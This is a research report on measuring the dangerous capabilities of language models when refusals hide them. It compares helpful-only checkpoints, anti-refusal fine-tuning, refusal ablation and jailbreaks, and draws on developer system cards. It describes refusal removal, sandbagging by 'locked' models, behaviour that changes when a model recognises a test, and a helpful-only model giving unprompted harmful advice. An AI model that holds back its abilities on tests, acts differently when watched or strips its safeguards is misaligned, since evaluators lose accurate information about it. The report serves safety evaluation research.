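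A lock better represents a different danger, in which a model complies with a request but holds back the useful part. Taylor and colleagues suggest that anti-refusal training could cause this if it corrects only open refusals, because the model might learn to give poor answers instead of declining. The compliance rate would then rise while the answers stayed bad. Nobody has shown that this happened in Taylor and colleagues' anti-refusal runs, where ordinary damage from fine-tuning could equally explain the falling scores.

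## What developers and outside evaluators report

A developer can use any of the four routes because it has the checkpoints, the training data and the weights. Companies describe some of their choices in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI train helpful-only versions to test for dangerous capabilities, but they publish few details of the training and seldom give separate scores for each version.

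### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 says the company tested three kinds of model for dangerous capabilities: several checkpoints with broad safety training, several helpful-only checkpoints, and the release candidate. It describes the helpful-only checkpoints as models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed".

This wording could describe a branch trained without refusals or a checkpoint later trained to comply. Anthropic also uses the phrase "helpful-only training", which suggests that it didn't rely on ablation or prompting. An unmodified early checkpoint would probably have refused some requests. Anthropic first taught Opus 4.6 how to behave by training it on reasoning transcripts from older Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5, and those transcripts may well have included refusals.

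Different tests used different versions.

| Test of Opus 4.6 | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Automated biology tests | Safety-trained checkpoints, helpful-only checkpoints and the final model, with the highest score reported |
| Biology trials with human participants, and probing by experts | A helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint |
| Search for refusals and deliberate underperformance | Two partly trained checkpoints, the final model and a helpful-only checkpoint |
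| Misalignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute | An early checkpoint that still refused some requests |

Some checkpoints scored better on weapons-related science and others on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Anthropic counted the best score any of them achieved, so a reader can't tell whether a helpful-only checkpoint or the final model produced a given result.

Taking the highest score is cautious, but it favours lucky runs. Suppose five checkpoints would each average 50% over many runs, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 53.5%. The highest score may also understate what the model can do. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4.6 reached 0.79, compared with 0.845 for Opus 4.5 and 0.89 for Sonnet 4.5, a generally weaker model. Either chance raised the older models' scores relative to the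 newer one's, or the test didn't bring out everything the newer model could do.

### The version behind the biology decision

Anthropic based its decision about the most serious biological risks mainly on a helpful-only version of one earlier checkpoint. The question was whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources. The model scored above the thresholds of most of the automated tests, so those tests could no longer rule this out. Anthropic therefore relied on expert probing and on uplift trials, which compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. These take days to run, so the company could not wait for the final model.

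In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Those who used Opus 4.6 made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have treated an average below 1.8 as worrying. The group that used Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial did better, averaging 5.6. Different time limits are a likelier explanation for this than an unfinished Opus 4.6 checkpoint or one damaged by the removal of its refusals. The Opus 4 group averaged 8.4 errors in two days, the Opus 4.6 group 6.6 in three, and the Opus 4.5 group 5.6 in four. Any damage would also have had to be severe to account for the gap between 6.6 errors and 1.8.

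Anthropic is confident that the earlier checkpoint had comparable abilities because it performed comparably on the automated tests. These tests were no longer useful for ruling out danger, but they could still show a difference between two models as long as neither was close to full marks. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a set of virology questions where experts averaged 22%, which left plenty of room for a difference to show. The comparison is weaker evidence about how well the checkpoint would work with a person for three days.

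### How Anthropic looked for refusals

A model labeled "helpful-only" may still refuse some requests, so Anthropic ran two checks. For the first, it randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search them for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers. For tests that used a helpful-only model, the sample included only that model's transcripts. A researcher then reviewed the cases Sonnet flagged. Anthropic reports finding no explicit sandbagging but gives no refusal rate for the helpful-only model.

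The second check compared checkpoints on about 200 tasks to find any on which an earlier checkpoint clearly beat a later one. This meant that the earlier checkpoint's 30th-percentile score (a fairly poor run) exceeded the later one's 70th-percentile score (a fairly good run). Eight tasks met this standard, and three of them concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. On those three, the later safety-trained checkpoints scored badly because they often refused, while the helpful-only checkpoint did not refuse and scored highly. An evaluator with only the later safety-trained checkpoints would have underestimated the model on all three.

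Two more weapons-related tasks showed a drop, but refusals were too rare on both to explain it. Anthropic thinks the cause is harmless but does not fully understand it. The results on the remaining three tasks had ordinary explanations, such as a quirk in how the model handled short contexts.

The count of three tasks out of about 200 can't be used to estimate how often refusals lower scores, because the check detects only refusals that become more common during training. If every safety-trained checkpoint had refused a task equally often, no earlier checkpoint would have outscored a later one, and the check would have missed the task.

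For cybersecurity, Anthropic monitored refusals and found that they did not reduce performance. It gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge and counted a success if any attempt worked, so occasional refusals have little effect on the score. A model that solves a challenge on 20% of its attempts has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in 30 attempts (1 − 0.8³⁰). If it also refuses half the time, it solves the challenge on only 10% of attempts, but the chance of at least one success is still 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰). A challenge that the model refused every time would still count as a failure.

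Settings that improve a model's performance can also make it refuse more. Anthropic used extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, for most of its weapons-related tests because this raises the chance of success. In separate behavioural audits, Opus 4.6 was more likely to comply with harmful requests when extended thinking was switched off. An evaluator who has only the safety-trained model may therefore have to accept more refusals to get its best reasoning, a tradeoff that a helpful-only model avoids.

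Refusals are also only one reason for a low score, since the tools a model is given can affect the result. In a test of speeding up computer code, which the model had no reason to refuse, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set.

### Suppressing refusal inside Opus 4.6

Anthropic also tried a method related to refusal ablation on Opus 4.6, to check for hidden underperformance on ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, two biology tests that Zhu and colleagues also used. Anthropic pushed the model's activations away from two refusal vectors by a fixed amount while the model answered, which is closer to Arditi and colleagues' subtraction than to ablation. It kept the push small, at roughly the greatest strength that did not produce strange output.

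Neither vector significantly changed accuracy, which suggests that suppressing refusal at that strength did little damage, at least on these two tests. The model was probably answering the questions already, so the results don't show that the method would get it to answer questions it would otherwise refuse.

By comparison, Zhu and colleagues' jailbreaks lowered the same model's accuracy by an average of 3.0 points on ProtocolQA and 13.1 points on Cloning Scenarios. These results favour changing the model's activations over prompting it, but the two experiments used different set-ups and neither involved overcoming a real refusal. Anthropic's researchers have used earlier checkpoints, helpful-only training, refusal vectors and jailbreaks on Opus 4.6, so they could compare all four on one frontier model, but the published results don't include the same tests for every version.

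### Later Claude models

A model with fewer safeguards can still refuse requests, so it is not necessarily helpful-only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has fewer safeguards, but it refused malicious requests in agent tests about as often as other recent Claude models. An outsider with access to Mythos would therefore still have to deal with refusals. Anthropic also mentions a separate helpful-only version.

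For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports one test on both the helpful-only version and the fully trained version. The test measured whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign. The helpful-only version was well below the ability needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained version kept refusing.

Anthropic also uses helpful-only models as research tools. For part of its work on Opus 4.6, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 conducted and scored about 2,400 test conversations. This use resembles the original use of helpful-only models in Constitutional AI.

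### OpenAI, Google and other developers

Bowen and colleagues surveyed what companies had published by early 2025. They considered OpenAI's system card for o1 the best example, because it gave separate results for versions before and after safeguards, with figures and descriptions of the methods. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but had not specified how rarely it refused, and had published no results with safeguards. The company now uses the term "helpful-only" and also publishes tests of its safeguards, but the Opus 4.6 card still does not give the helpful-only model's refusal rate.

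Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Google said this model refused more often than earlier ones but did not say how often. Its cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data, so a customer could have removed the refusals and obtained a version whose dangerous capabilities Google had not reported. Bowen and colleagues found no detailed results of either kind from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Their survey predates several generations of models, so it is weak evidence about what these companies do now.

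### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss covered more than most system cards do, because an attacker who has a model's published weights can both remove its refusals and train it to be better at causing harm. Wallace and colleagues tried to do both before the release, which they call malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with RL while it could browse the web. For cybersecurity, they had it write code and use tools to solve capture-the-flag challenges, exercises that involve breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

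The version with only anti-refusal training, described earlier, makes it possible to split the gain in score into two parts:

total gain = (anti-refusal score − original score) + (malicious fine-tuning score − anti-refusal score).

Suppose the original model scores 30% on a test, the anti-refusal version 45% and the maliciously fine-tuned version 60%. Removing refusals then accounts for 15 points of the 30-point gain, and training in the subject accounts for the other 15. The split is approximate, because anti-refusal training might damage the model and subject training might then repair the damage.

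Wallace and colleagues compared the maliciously fine-tuned model with open-weight and closed models and found that it did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI reports in the gpt-oss model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

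OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers a better open model for biology than they already had. The company concluded that it would not, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The comparison was strict, since the existing models had not been given the same fine-tuning and might have scored higher with it.

The finding that gpt-oss stayed below "High" is only as reliable as OpenAI's attempt to push the model above that threshold. OpenAI argues that it used one of the best training systems in the field, so few attackers could do better with the methods of the time. But attackers can apply later methods to the published weights, which can't be withdrawn. The study used only fine-tuning, so it can't show whether ablation would have estimated the original model's abilities better or more cheaply.

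METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's method. OpenAI initially gave the outside reviewers an early draft of the paper with preliminary results. METR focused on whether the method could answer OpenAI's question about the "High" threshold. It did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR checked the reasoning behind OpenAI's result but did not independently repeat the tests. The experiments covered two of the three kinds of risk that OpenAI tracks.

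### What outside evaluators receive

Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards in place. METR tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way, and the UK government's AI Security Institute did the same with four models it did not name. METR measured autonomous work and AI research, where refusals presumably matter less than in biology. The institute also tested knowledge of chemistry and biology, where refusals can hide much of what a model knows.

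More recently, the institute tested Opus 4.6 for three working days, looking for signs that it would sabotage AI safety research. The early checkpoint it received was not helpful-only. According to the institute's summary in Anthropic's system card, the model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 often completed the technical work while stating its disapproval of the research.

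An ordinary checkpoint was the right choice for this test because the institute wanted to know how the model tends to behave, and removing its refusals could have changed that behaviour. Testing whether the model can help design a weapon requires a helpful-only version, and testing whether its safeguards work requires the complete product with its classifiers on. "Access to the model" can mean any of these, so an evaluator's report is hard to interpret unless it specifies which version was tested.

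Published accounts of some of the most important outside tests omit which version of the model was tested. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week on Opus 4.6, giving it hundreds of cybersecurity challenges and testing how well it assisted experts. It also had the model suggest protocols and ideas to biology experts. Anthropic does not say whether the center had a helpful-only model, an ordinary one with the classifiers disabled, or the version that customers use. Low scores would mean something different in each case. Charnock and colleagues list helpful-only models and disabled classifiers separately, and evaluators would resolve this ambiguity if they did the same in their reports.

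Evaluators also get little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received one early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before the model's release. The model often remarked that it was being tested, and Apollo decided it could not learn much without lengthy further experiments, so it gave no formal assessment. An outside team with so little time could run a ready-made helpful-only model through existing tests, but would struggle to build and check one of its own, even with access to the weights.

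### The case for reporting both results

Bowen and colleagues argue that developers should report what a model can do without safeguards and how well the safeguards hold. They set out four possible results and what each would imply.

| | Safeguarded model reliably refuses | Safeguarded model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer online or to publish the weights | Probably safe for now, but safeguards need improvement before a more capable model arrives |
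| **Dangerous ability found without safeguards** | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, if the company protects the weights | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Either result alone leaves two of these possibilities open. A model that refuses everything might be unable to help with a weapon, or it might be able to help once someone steals its weights and removes the refusals.

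They illustrated the argument with four deployed models and the hazardous-chemistry questions described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%, while o1 and GPT-4o each answered at least 70% correctly. Claude, Gemini and o1 complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous open requests, while GPT-4o complied with more. If 60% accuracy were unacceptably high, GPT-4o would need better safeguards before any release, and o1 could be offered online only if its weights were protected. Claude and Gemini might be safe even with published weights. If anything up to 80% were acceptable, all four might be safe to release, but GPT-4o's weak refusals would still be a warning for its successors.

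The case study shows how to use the two results but measures neither well. Bowen and colleagues had no access to helpful-only versions, so the accuracy figures come from deployed models answering questions they rarely refuse. Their additional tests on Llama 3 partly support this substitution, since fine-tuning those models to comply greatly reduced refusals without lowering accuracy on the same questions. The compliance figures come from only 39 requests, and 10–15% of 39 is about four to six requests. The sample is large enough to separate GPT-4o from the other three models, but not to rank those three.

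Results with safeguards on can be misleading too, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic suppressed some of the activations in Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse. Refusal rates may therefore be higher in tests than in real use. But Anthropic says suspecting a test may instead be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

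### Objections

One objection is that a company should only have to show either that a model has no dangerous abilities or that it can't be made to comply with harmful requests. Bowen and colleagues reply that testing both also helps the company prepare for its next model, which may be more capable and have the same weak safeguards. This is a good reason to collect both results, but less reason to delay releasing a model that has already proved harmless without safeguards. The objection is also weaker when it relies on a model's refusals, because nobody can try every jailbreak.

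The work of testing a second version is a more practical concern, and it depends on the kind of test. Automated questions take little effort to run again, but uplift trials take much more, since the virology trial alone occupied PhD-level experts for three days. A company can avoid running such a trial twice by measuring ability once on a helpful-only version and then measuring how often the deployed model refuses similar requests. Making a good helpful-only version takes more work than the extra testing. Anthropic already makes several for each major model, while a small developer might have to use ablation, which is easy to apply but takes more work to check.

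A helpful-only version is also dangerous to keep, because anyone who stole it would not have to remove any refusals. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that building one outside the usual training process adds to this risk, and recommend strong security and restricted access. The risk is new only for companies that would otherwise never make such a model. Building one adds little risk if the company plans to publish the weights, since attackers will then be able to make their own version.

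Publishing detailed results could also show attackers which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking. Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, and share the full results and methods confidentially with government institutes. They also want those institutes to have access to the helpful-only versions. Part of this already happens; Anthropic promised the British and American institutes a minimally redacted copy of its report on Opus 4.6's capabilities. For nuclear risks, a US government agency tests Anthropic's models and tells the company only the general results, which Anthropic does not publish.

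## From a modified model's score to the deployed model's capabilities

To correct a helpful-only model's score, an evaluator needs to define what the score should estimate and have some idea of what raises or lowers it.

### What the score should estimate

The deployed model's true capability on a task is the best performance its weights would reliably give if the model tried the task and did not refuse. This definition adapts Harding and Sharadin's proposal, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried".

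This account of trying doesn't assume that models have intentions. A model counts as trying to add two numbers if addition explains its output better than anything else does, and an evaluator can test this by changing the question. The answer should change when 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A stock apology fails this test because it stays the same whatever the numbers are. A refusal therefore doesn't count as a failed attempt, so it isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability.

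Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights. They treat the prompt, the sampling settings and any filters as conditions of the test. On their account, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. By this definition, a jailbroken model is still the deployed model, but a fine-tuned or ablated one is a different model.

However, the conditions must not supply the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. To test whether a model can translate single French words, it is reasonable to ask it to imitate a professional translator, but not to include a French–English dictionary in the prompt. They note that their definition covers what someone could misuse through a chat service, but not what an attacker with the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.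 Measuring only the deployed model's own capability is therefore too narrow if the developer plans to publish the weights, which is why OpenAI also trained a version of gpt-oss to be dangerous.

An evaluator should also define "reliably" numerically, by deciding in advance how many attempts each model gets and how many must succeed, because a model that succeeds once in ten attempts could be judged incapable or dangerous depending on the standard. Harding and Sharadin point out that for some harmful abilities a single success may be cause for concern.

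### Five sources of error

A modified model's score can differ from the deployed model's true capability for five reasons.

- Training stage: a checkpoint or a separate branch has had different training from the deployed model. Missing training usually lowers the score, though a skill can also decline late in training, in which case the earlier model scores too high.
- Damage: removing the refusals also removes some skill, or a jailbreak makes the question harder to answer. This lowers the score.
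- Residual refusal: the model still declines some questions, or leaves out the part that matters. This lowers the score.
- Weak elicitation: the evaluator uses a poor prompt, withholds useful tools or allows too little time for reasoning. This also lowers the score.
- Added ability: the model learns something about the subject while losing its refusals. This raises the score.

As a rough sum,

measured score = true capability + stage difference + added ability − damage − residual refusal − weak elicitation,

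where the stage difference is usually negative. The terms interact, since nobody can see damage in an answer that the model refused to give, but the sum shows why most scores come out too low. The next table applies it to the four routes.

| Source of error | Earlier checkpoint | Anti-refusal fine-tuning | Refusal ablation | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training stage | Usually lowers the score | None, if it starts from the final weights | None, if it starts from the final weights | None |
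| Damage | None | Ranges from slight to severe | Usually slight | Depends on the jailbreak |
| Residual refusal | Often substantial | Near zero at best | Varies by model and method | Often substantial |
| Weak elicitation | Severe in base models | Same as for the deployed model | Same as for the deployed model | Worse, because the prompt also has to get past refusals |
| Added ability | Unlikely | Possible, and likely if the training covers the tested subject | Unlikely | Only if the prompt gives away part of the answer |

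A helpful-only branch differs from an earlier checkpoint in that its training is complete, so its stage difference could go either way.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study contains examples of several of these errors. The released model scored 0.0 on Gryphon Free Response, a test of open-ended biology questions, because it refused to answer. After training for biology, the model beat the human experts' score. Residual refusal had hidden nearly all of the model's ability on this test, but it explains little on most of the study's other biology tests. The safety-trained model rarely refused on those, so any gains must have come mainly from new skill or better use of existing skill.

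The training probably added to the model's abilities, because Wallace and colleagues included the WMDP questions on biology and chemistry, the Cloning Scenarios test and the biology part of GPQA in the training data. Those are sensible choices for a worst-case attack, but the trained model's score on any of these tests would partly reflect memorization. The main results come from other tests.

The study also has a small training-stage error because the team worked from a near-final checkpoint. Wallace and colleagues describe the checkpoint's capabilities as similar to the released model's but warn that the scores are not exactly comparable with those in the model card. They also checked for one form of weak elicitation by having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. Adding more copies didn't improve the score on the two tests they tried, though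 a better prompt or better tools could still have helped.

### An invented example

In this example, which uses invented figures, an evaluator gives 400 open questions on a dangerous subject to models from all four routes. The earlier checkpoint gets 52% right, the fine-tuned model 61%, the ablated model 58% and the jailbroken model 49%. The evaluator also counts refusals and runs each model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. The unmodified deployed model scores 80% on these harmless tasks.

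| Route | Score | Questions refused | Score on harmless tasks | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 52% | 5% | 72% | 61% |
| Anti-refusal fine-tuning | 61% | 1% | 76% | 65% |
| Refusal ablation | 58% | 4% | 78% | 62% |
| Jailbreak | 49% | 12% | 72% | 62% |

The last column comes from

estimate = [score/(1 − share refused)] × (deployed model's harmless score)/(modified model's harmless score).

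For ablation this gives (58/0.96) × (80/78) = 62. The first factor assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. The second assumes that the modification reduced skill by the same proportion on dangerous questions as on harmless ones. For the checkpoint, the second factor corrects for missing training instead of damage.

The highest of the four raw scores is a better starting point than their average. The average is 55%, lower than the ablated model's own score, because most of the errors push scores down. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a system that completes a task certainly has the ability to do so, and may do better in real use. Its success therefore sets a lower bound on its capability. A modified model's success sets a lower bound for the deployed model only if the modification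 added no ability.

In the example, that makes the ablated model's 58% a safer lower bound than the fine-tuned model's 61%. Ablation doesn't train the model on any answers, so any knowledge the ablated model shows almost certainly came from the deployed model. The fine-tuned model lost 4 points on harmless tasks yet scored highest on the dangerous ones, so it may have learned some of the subject from its training examples. To check, the evaluator could fine-tune a second copy on compliant answers about other subjects only. If that copy also scored about 61%, the lower bound could rise to 61%. If it scored 57%, the first copy's extra 4 points would probably reflect knowledge gained in fine-tuning.

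Chance also affects the scores. With 400 questions, a score of 58% has a standard error of √(0.58 × 0.42/400), or about 2.5 points. A cautious evaluator who wanted 95% confidence would put the lower bound near 54%, and could not say from these scores alone that fine-tuning really beat ablation.

The corrected figure of 62% is a best guess, not a bound. Such estimates are more reliable when the corrections are small. If the ablated model had answered every refused question correctly, its raw score would have risen only from 58% to 62%. The jailbroken model's score would have risen from 49% to 61%, so its corrected estimate depends much more on a guess about how it would have answered the questions it refused.

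A helpful-only model's score can also serve as a rough upper limit on what an outsider can extract from the deployed model. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent the most that an attacker could get from the closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. The same score is still a lower bound on what the model itself can do, so it is a reliable upper limit for attackers only if the helpful-only version has lost little skill.

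### When agreement between routes helps

Three of the four corrected estimates in the example lie within about one point of each other. Harding and Sharadin list such agreement, which psychologists call convergent validity, as one reason to trust a measure of an ability. It is some evidence here because the methods can fail for different reasons. The checkpoint lacks late training, ablation may delete useful information, and a jailbreak may interfere with the task. It would be a coincidence if these problems left the same error after correction.

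However, all four models answered the same questions with the same instructions and no tools. If good tools would have raised the deployed model's score to 75%, every estimate would be too low, even though the estimates agree with each other.

The benefit of combining estimates can be calculated for random errors. If each of *n* estimates has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of their average has a standard deviation of

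σ√[(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*].

With four estimates and σ = 5 points, the standard error of their average is 2.5 points if the errors are independent and 4.6 if their correlation is 0.8. At that correlation, running all four routes is barely better than running one. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that affects all four equally, such as one caused by missing tools.

In one of Taylor and colleagues' experiments, two methods gave the same wrong result. Oak, the model locked only on hacking exercises, did no better on them after anti-refusal training or after training on other tasks, because neither method removes a lock that narrow. An evaluator could have taken the matching results as confirmation of a low score. Training on the hacking exercises themselves would have shown the error.

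Shared errors matter less when comparing two models, because damage or added skill that affects both equally cancels out. To find out whether filtering biology data had weakened gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had no such filtering, after giving both models the same anti-refusal training. The two did about equally well on biology, which suggests that the filtering had little effect, but the comparison can't show whether both scores were too low.

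### Checking for damage with harmless tasks

The deployed model answers harmless questions, so an evaluator can compare it directly with the modified model on harmless tasks. These tasks should resemble the dangerous test in everything except the danger. A 20-step laboratory procedure for a harmless organism matches a weapons-related procedure better than a multiple-choice biology quiz does, and repairing a program matches a cyberattack better than school mathematics does. The deployed model should also find the tasks about as hard as the dangerous ones, because if it scores close to 100%, small losses in the modified model won't show.

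Both models need the same tools, time and number of attempts. The harmless question also has to be placed inside the jailbreak prompt, and each jailbreak needs its own check because some reduce performance much more than others.

This check can miss damage that appears only on dangerous requests, and ablation may cause such damage. Harmful requests have a larger component along the refusal direction than harmless ones, so ablation changes the model's activations most on the requests that the evaluator cares about. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the math problems that Nikolić and colleagues reworded, should reveal more of this damage than ordinary questions. The neutral versions again serve as the baseline.

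Oak shows a worse failure. It scored 8 points below the original Llama model on part of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, whether or not its lock was active. Training on one example from that test recovered 7 of those points but did not improve performance on the hacking exercises. Someone checking Oak on reasoning problems would have found a loss unrelated to the lock, repaired most of it, and still underestimated the model's hacking ability.

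Harmless tasks are also a poor way to detect added ability. A model that has learned some virology from its anti-refusal examples won't necessarily do better at ordinary biology, and may do worse if it has forgotten other material. The evaluator would then respond to the lower biology score by correcting the virology score upwards when it was already too high, as happened with the fine-tuned model in the invented example.

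### Side effects on behaviour

A helpful-only model can behave differently from the deployed model in ways that have little to do with refusing. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes such effects in OpenAI's models. OpenAI made a helpful-only GPT-4o by removing refusals of safety-related requests from the post-training data, then training the model against a reward model to answer every query. In this report's terms, it is a helpful-only branch with added reinforcement for compliance.

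Wang and colleagues tested the helpful-only model on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, such as asking what it would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. The model's answers were misaligned 7% of the time. In about half of those, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life. Most of the rest were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities.

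The problem occurred only with a few kinds of prompt that were not typical of ordinary use, so 7% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in a capability test. But the model had learned to give harmful answers on request and sometimes gave them unasked, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the helpful-only training.

Further training can make this worse. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the helpful-only GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, it produced up to three times as many misaligned answers, mostly of the same kinds as before. They don't know whether other helpful-only models would react the same way. Evaluators often fine-tune a model to get its best performance on a task, so they should check its behaviour again afterwards, even if the new data are harmless.

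Wrong answers in the training data are a more serious risk. Fine-tuning on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate bad answers, the helpful-only and safety-trained versions became misaligned to a similar degree. But when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in health, law, car maintenance and programming, a helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning builds on answers the model already tends to give.

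Those experiments rewarded bad answers on purpose. An evaluator could do so by accident if the grader accepts answers that comply with the request but are wrong. The damage may be easy to reverse. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that training on 120 examples of secure code was enough to return a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code to 0% misalignment. That model had safety training, however, and extra training of a helpful-only model could bring back refusals or make it less capable.

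These side effects matter most in trials with people. A participant who receives insults or reckless advice may stop trusting the model and get less out of it, making the model look less useful than it is. They probably matter much less in automated tests with known answers.

### When a model recognises a test

The review *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour, but it cites an experiment by Aranguri and Bloom in which such suspicion raised refusal rates in Kimi K2.5. The kind of test the model suspects also seems to matter. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied this in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, using 55 harmful prompts that often led it to mention being tested. They collected 500 answers to each prompt, and another language model sorted the answers by what Qwen3-32B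 had written about a test in its reasoning.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of answers | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 4.0% | 77.2% |

Some prompts may look more like safety tests and also deserve refusal more, which would exaggerate the differences. The gap is still large when each prompt counts equally in the average. Qwen complied 57.3% of the time when it interpreted the request as a capability test and 25.2% when it interpreted it as a safety test. It refused least when it mentioned no test.

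The cause is less clear. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about one kind of test or the other into the model's reasoning, and compliance changed. But the paper's results and discussion give opposite directions for the change, so the experiment doesn't show whether thinking of a capability test makes the model comply. The study also doesn't show that an evaluator could raise compliance by announcing a capability test, because it looked at what the model concluded on its own. Nearly all the results come from one model and a small set of prompts chosen because they provoked suspicion.

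Even if the gap is only a correlation, it is a reason not to apply refusal rates from one set of prompts to another. An evaluator who used the refusal rate on blatantly harmful safety prompts to correct a score on technical questions could overcorrect badly. It is safer to count refusals in the transcripts that produced the score. The problem is greatest for jailbreaks, because they leave the safety training in place. A model that refuses almost nothing has few refusals for the framing to affect, though it could still give less complete answers.

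Searching a model's reasoning for mentions of a test won't catch every effect of test awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) separates recognising a test from saying so and from acting on it. The review also cites a study in which models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer without mentioning a test.

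### Unwilling, holding back or unable

A low score can mean that a model declined to help, gave worse answers than it could have, or lacks the ability. Only a lack of ability is reassuring, and each case calls for a different response from the evaluator.

Unwillingness is the easiest to recognise, and it is weak evidence about ability. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured three things separately in 12 commercial models: knowledge of hazardous chemistry and biology, resistance to persistent harmful requests, and how usable the answers were when a model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in resistance, and the more resistant ones did not give less usable answers once they complied. The correlations between the measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. Jin and colleagues also separated refusals by the model from requests that the service silently dropped, which reached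 78.6% for one model. Counting dropped requests as refusals would have attributed the service's filtering to the model. The judge model rated answers 18 points more harmful than experts did on a 100-point scale, so the study is better for ranking models than for estimating how dangerous any of them is.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect because the model appears to cooperate. Removing refusals may not help, as the locked models showed. One clue is a multiple-choice score well below chance, which *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows from tests psychologists use to catch people faking memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. A score of 10 would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand, so a person who scores that low must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

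The clue can reveal deliberate underperformance, but its absence doesn't rule it out. When the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. If the correct answers are spread evenly across four options, a model that always picks option B will score about 25%, the same as a model that knows nothing. Shuffling the options exposes the pattern, because the model still picks B when the correct answer moves. By Harding and Sharadin's test, such a model isn't trying to answer the question, so its score isn't evidence that it lacks the ability.

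Inability is the hardest to establish because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, a prompt nobody has found might still bring the ability out. An evaluator can at best try to make the model succeed and report how hard they tried. A failure is more convincing evidence of inability if the model answers without refusing, keeps its skill on matched harmless tasks, has the tools it needs, and has been trained on good examples of the task itself. Such training makes a high score doubtful because it may have added the ability, but added ability can't explain a failure.
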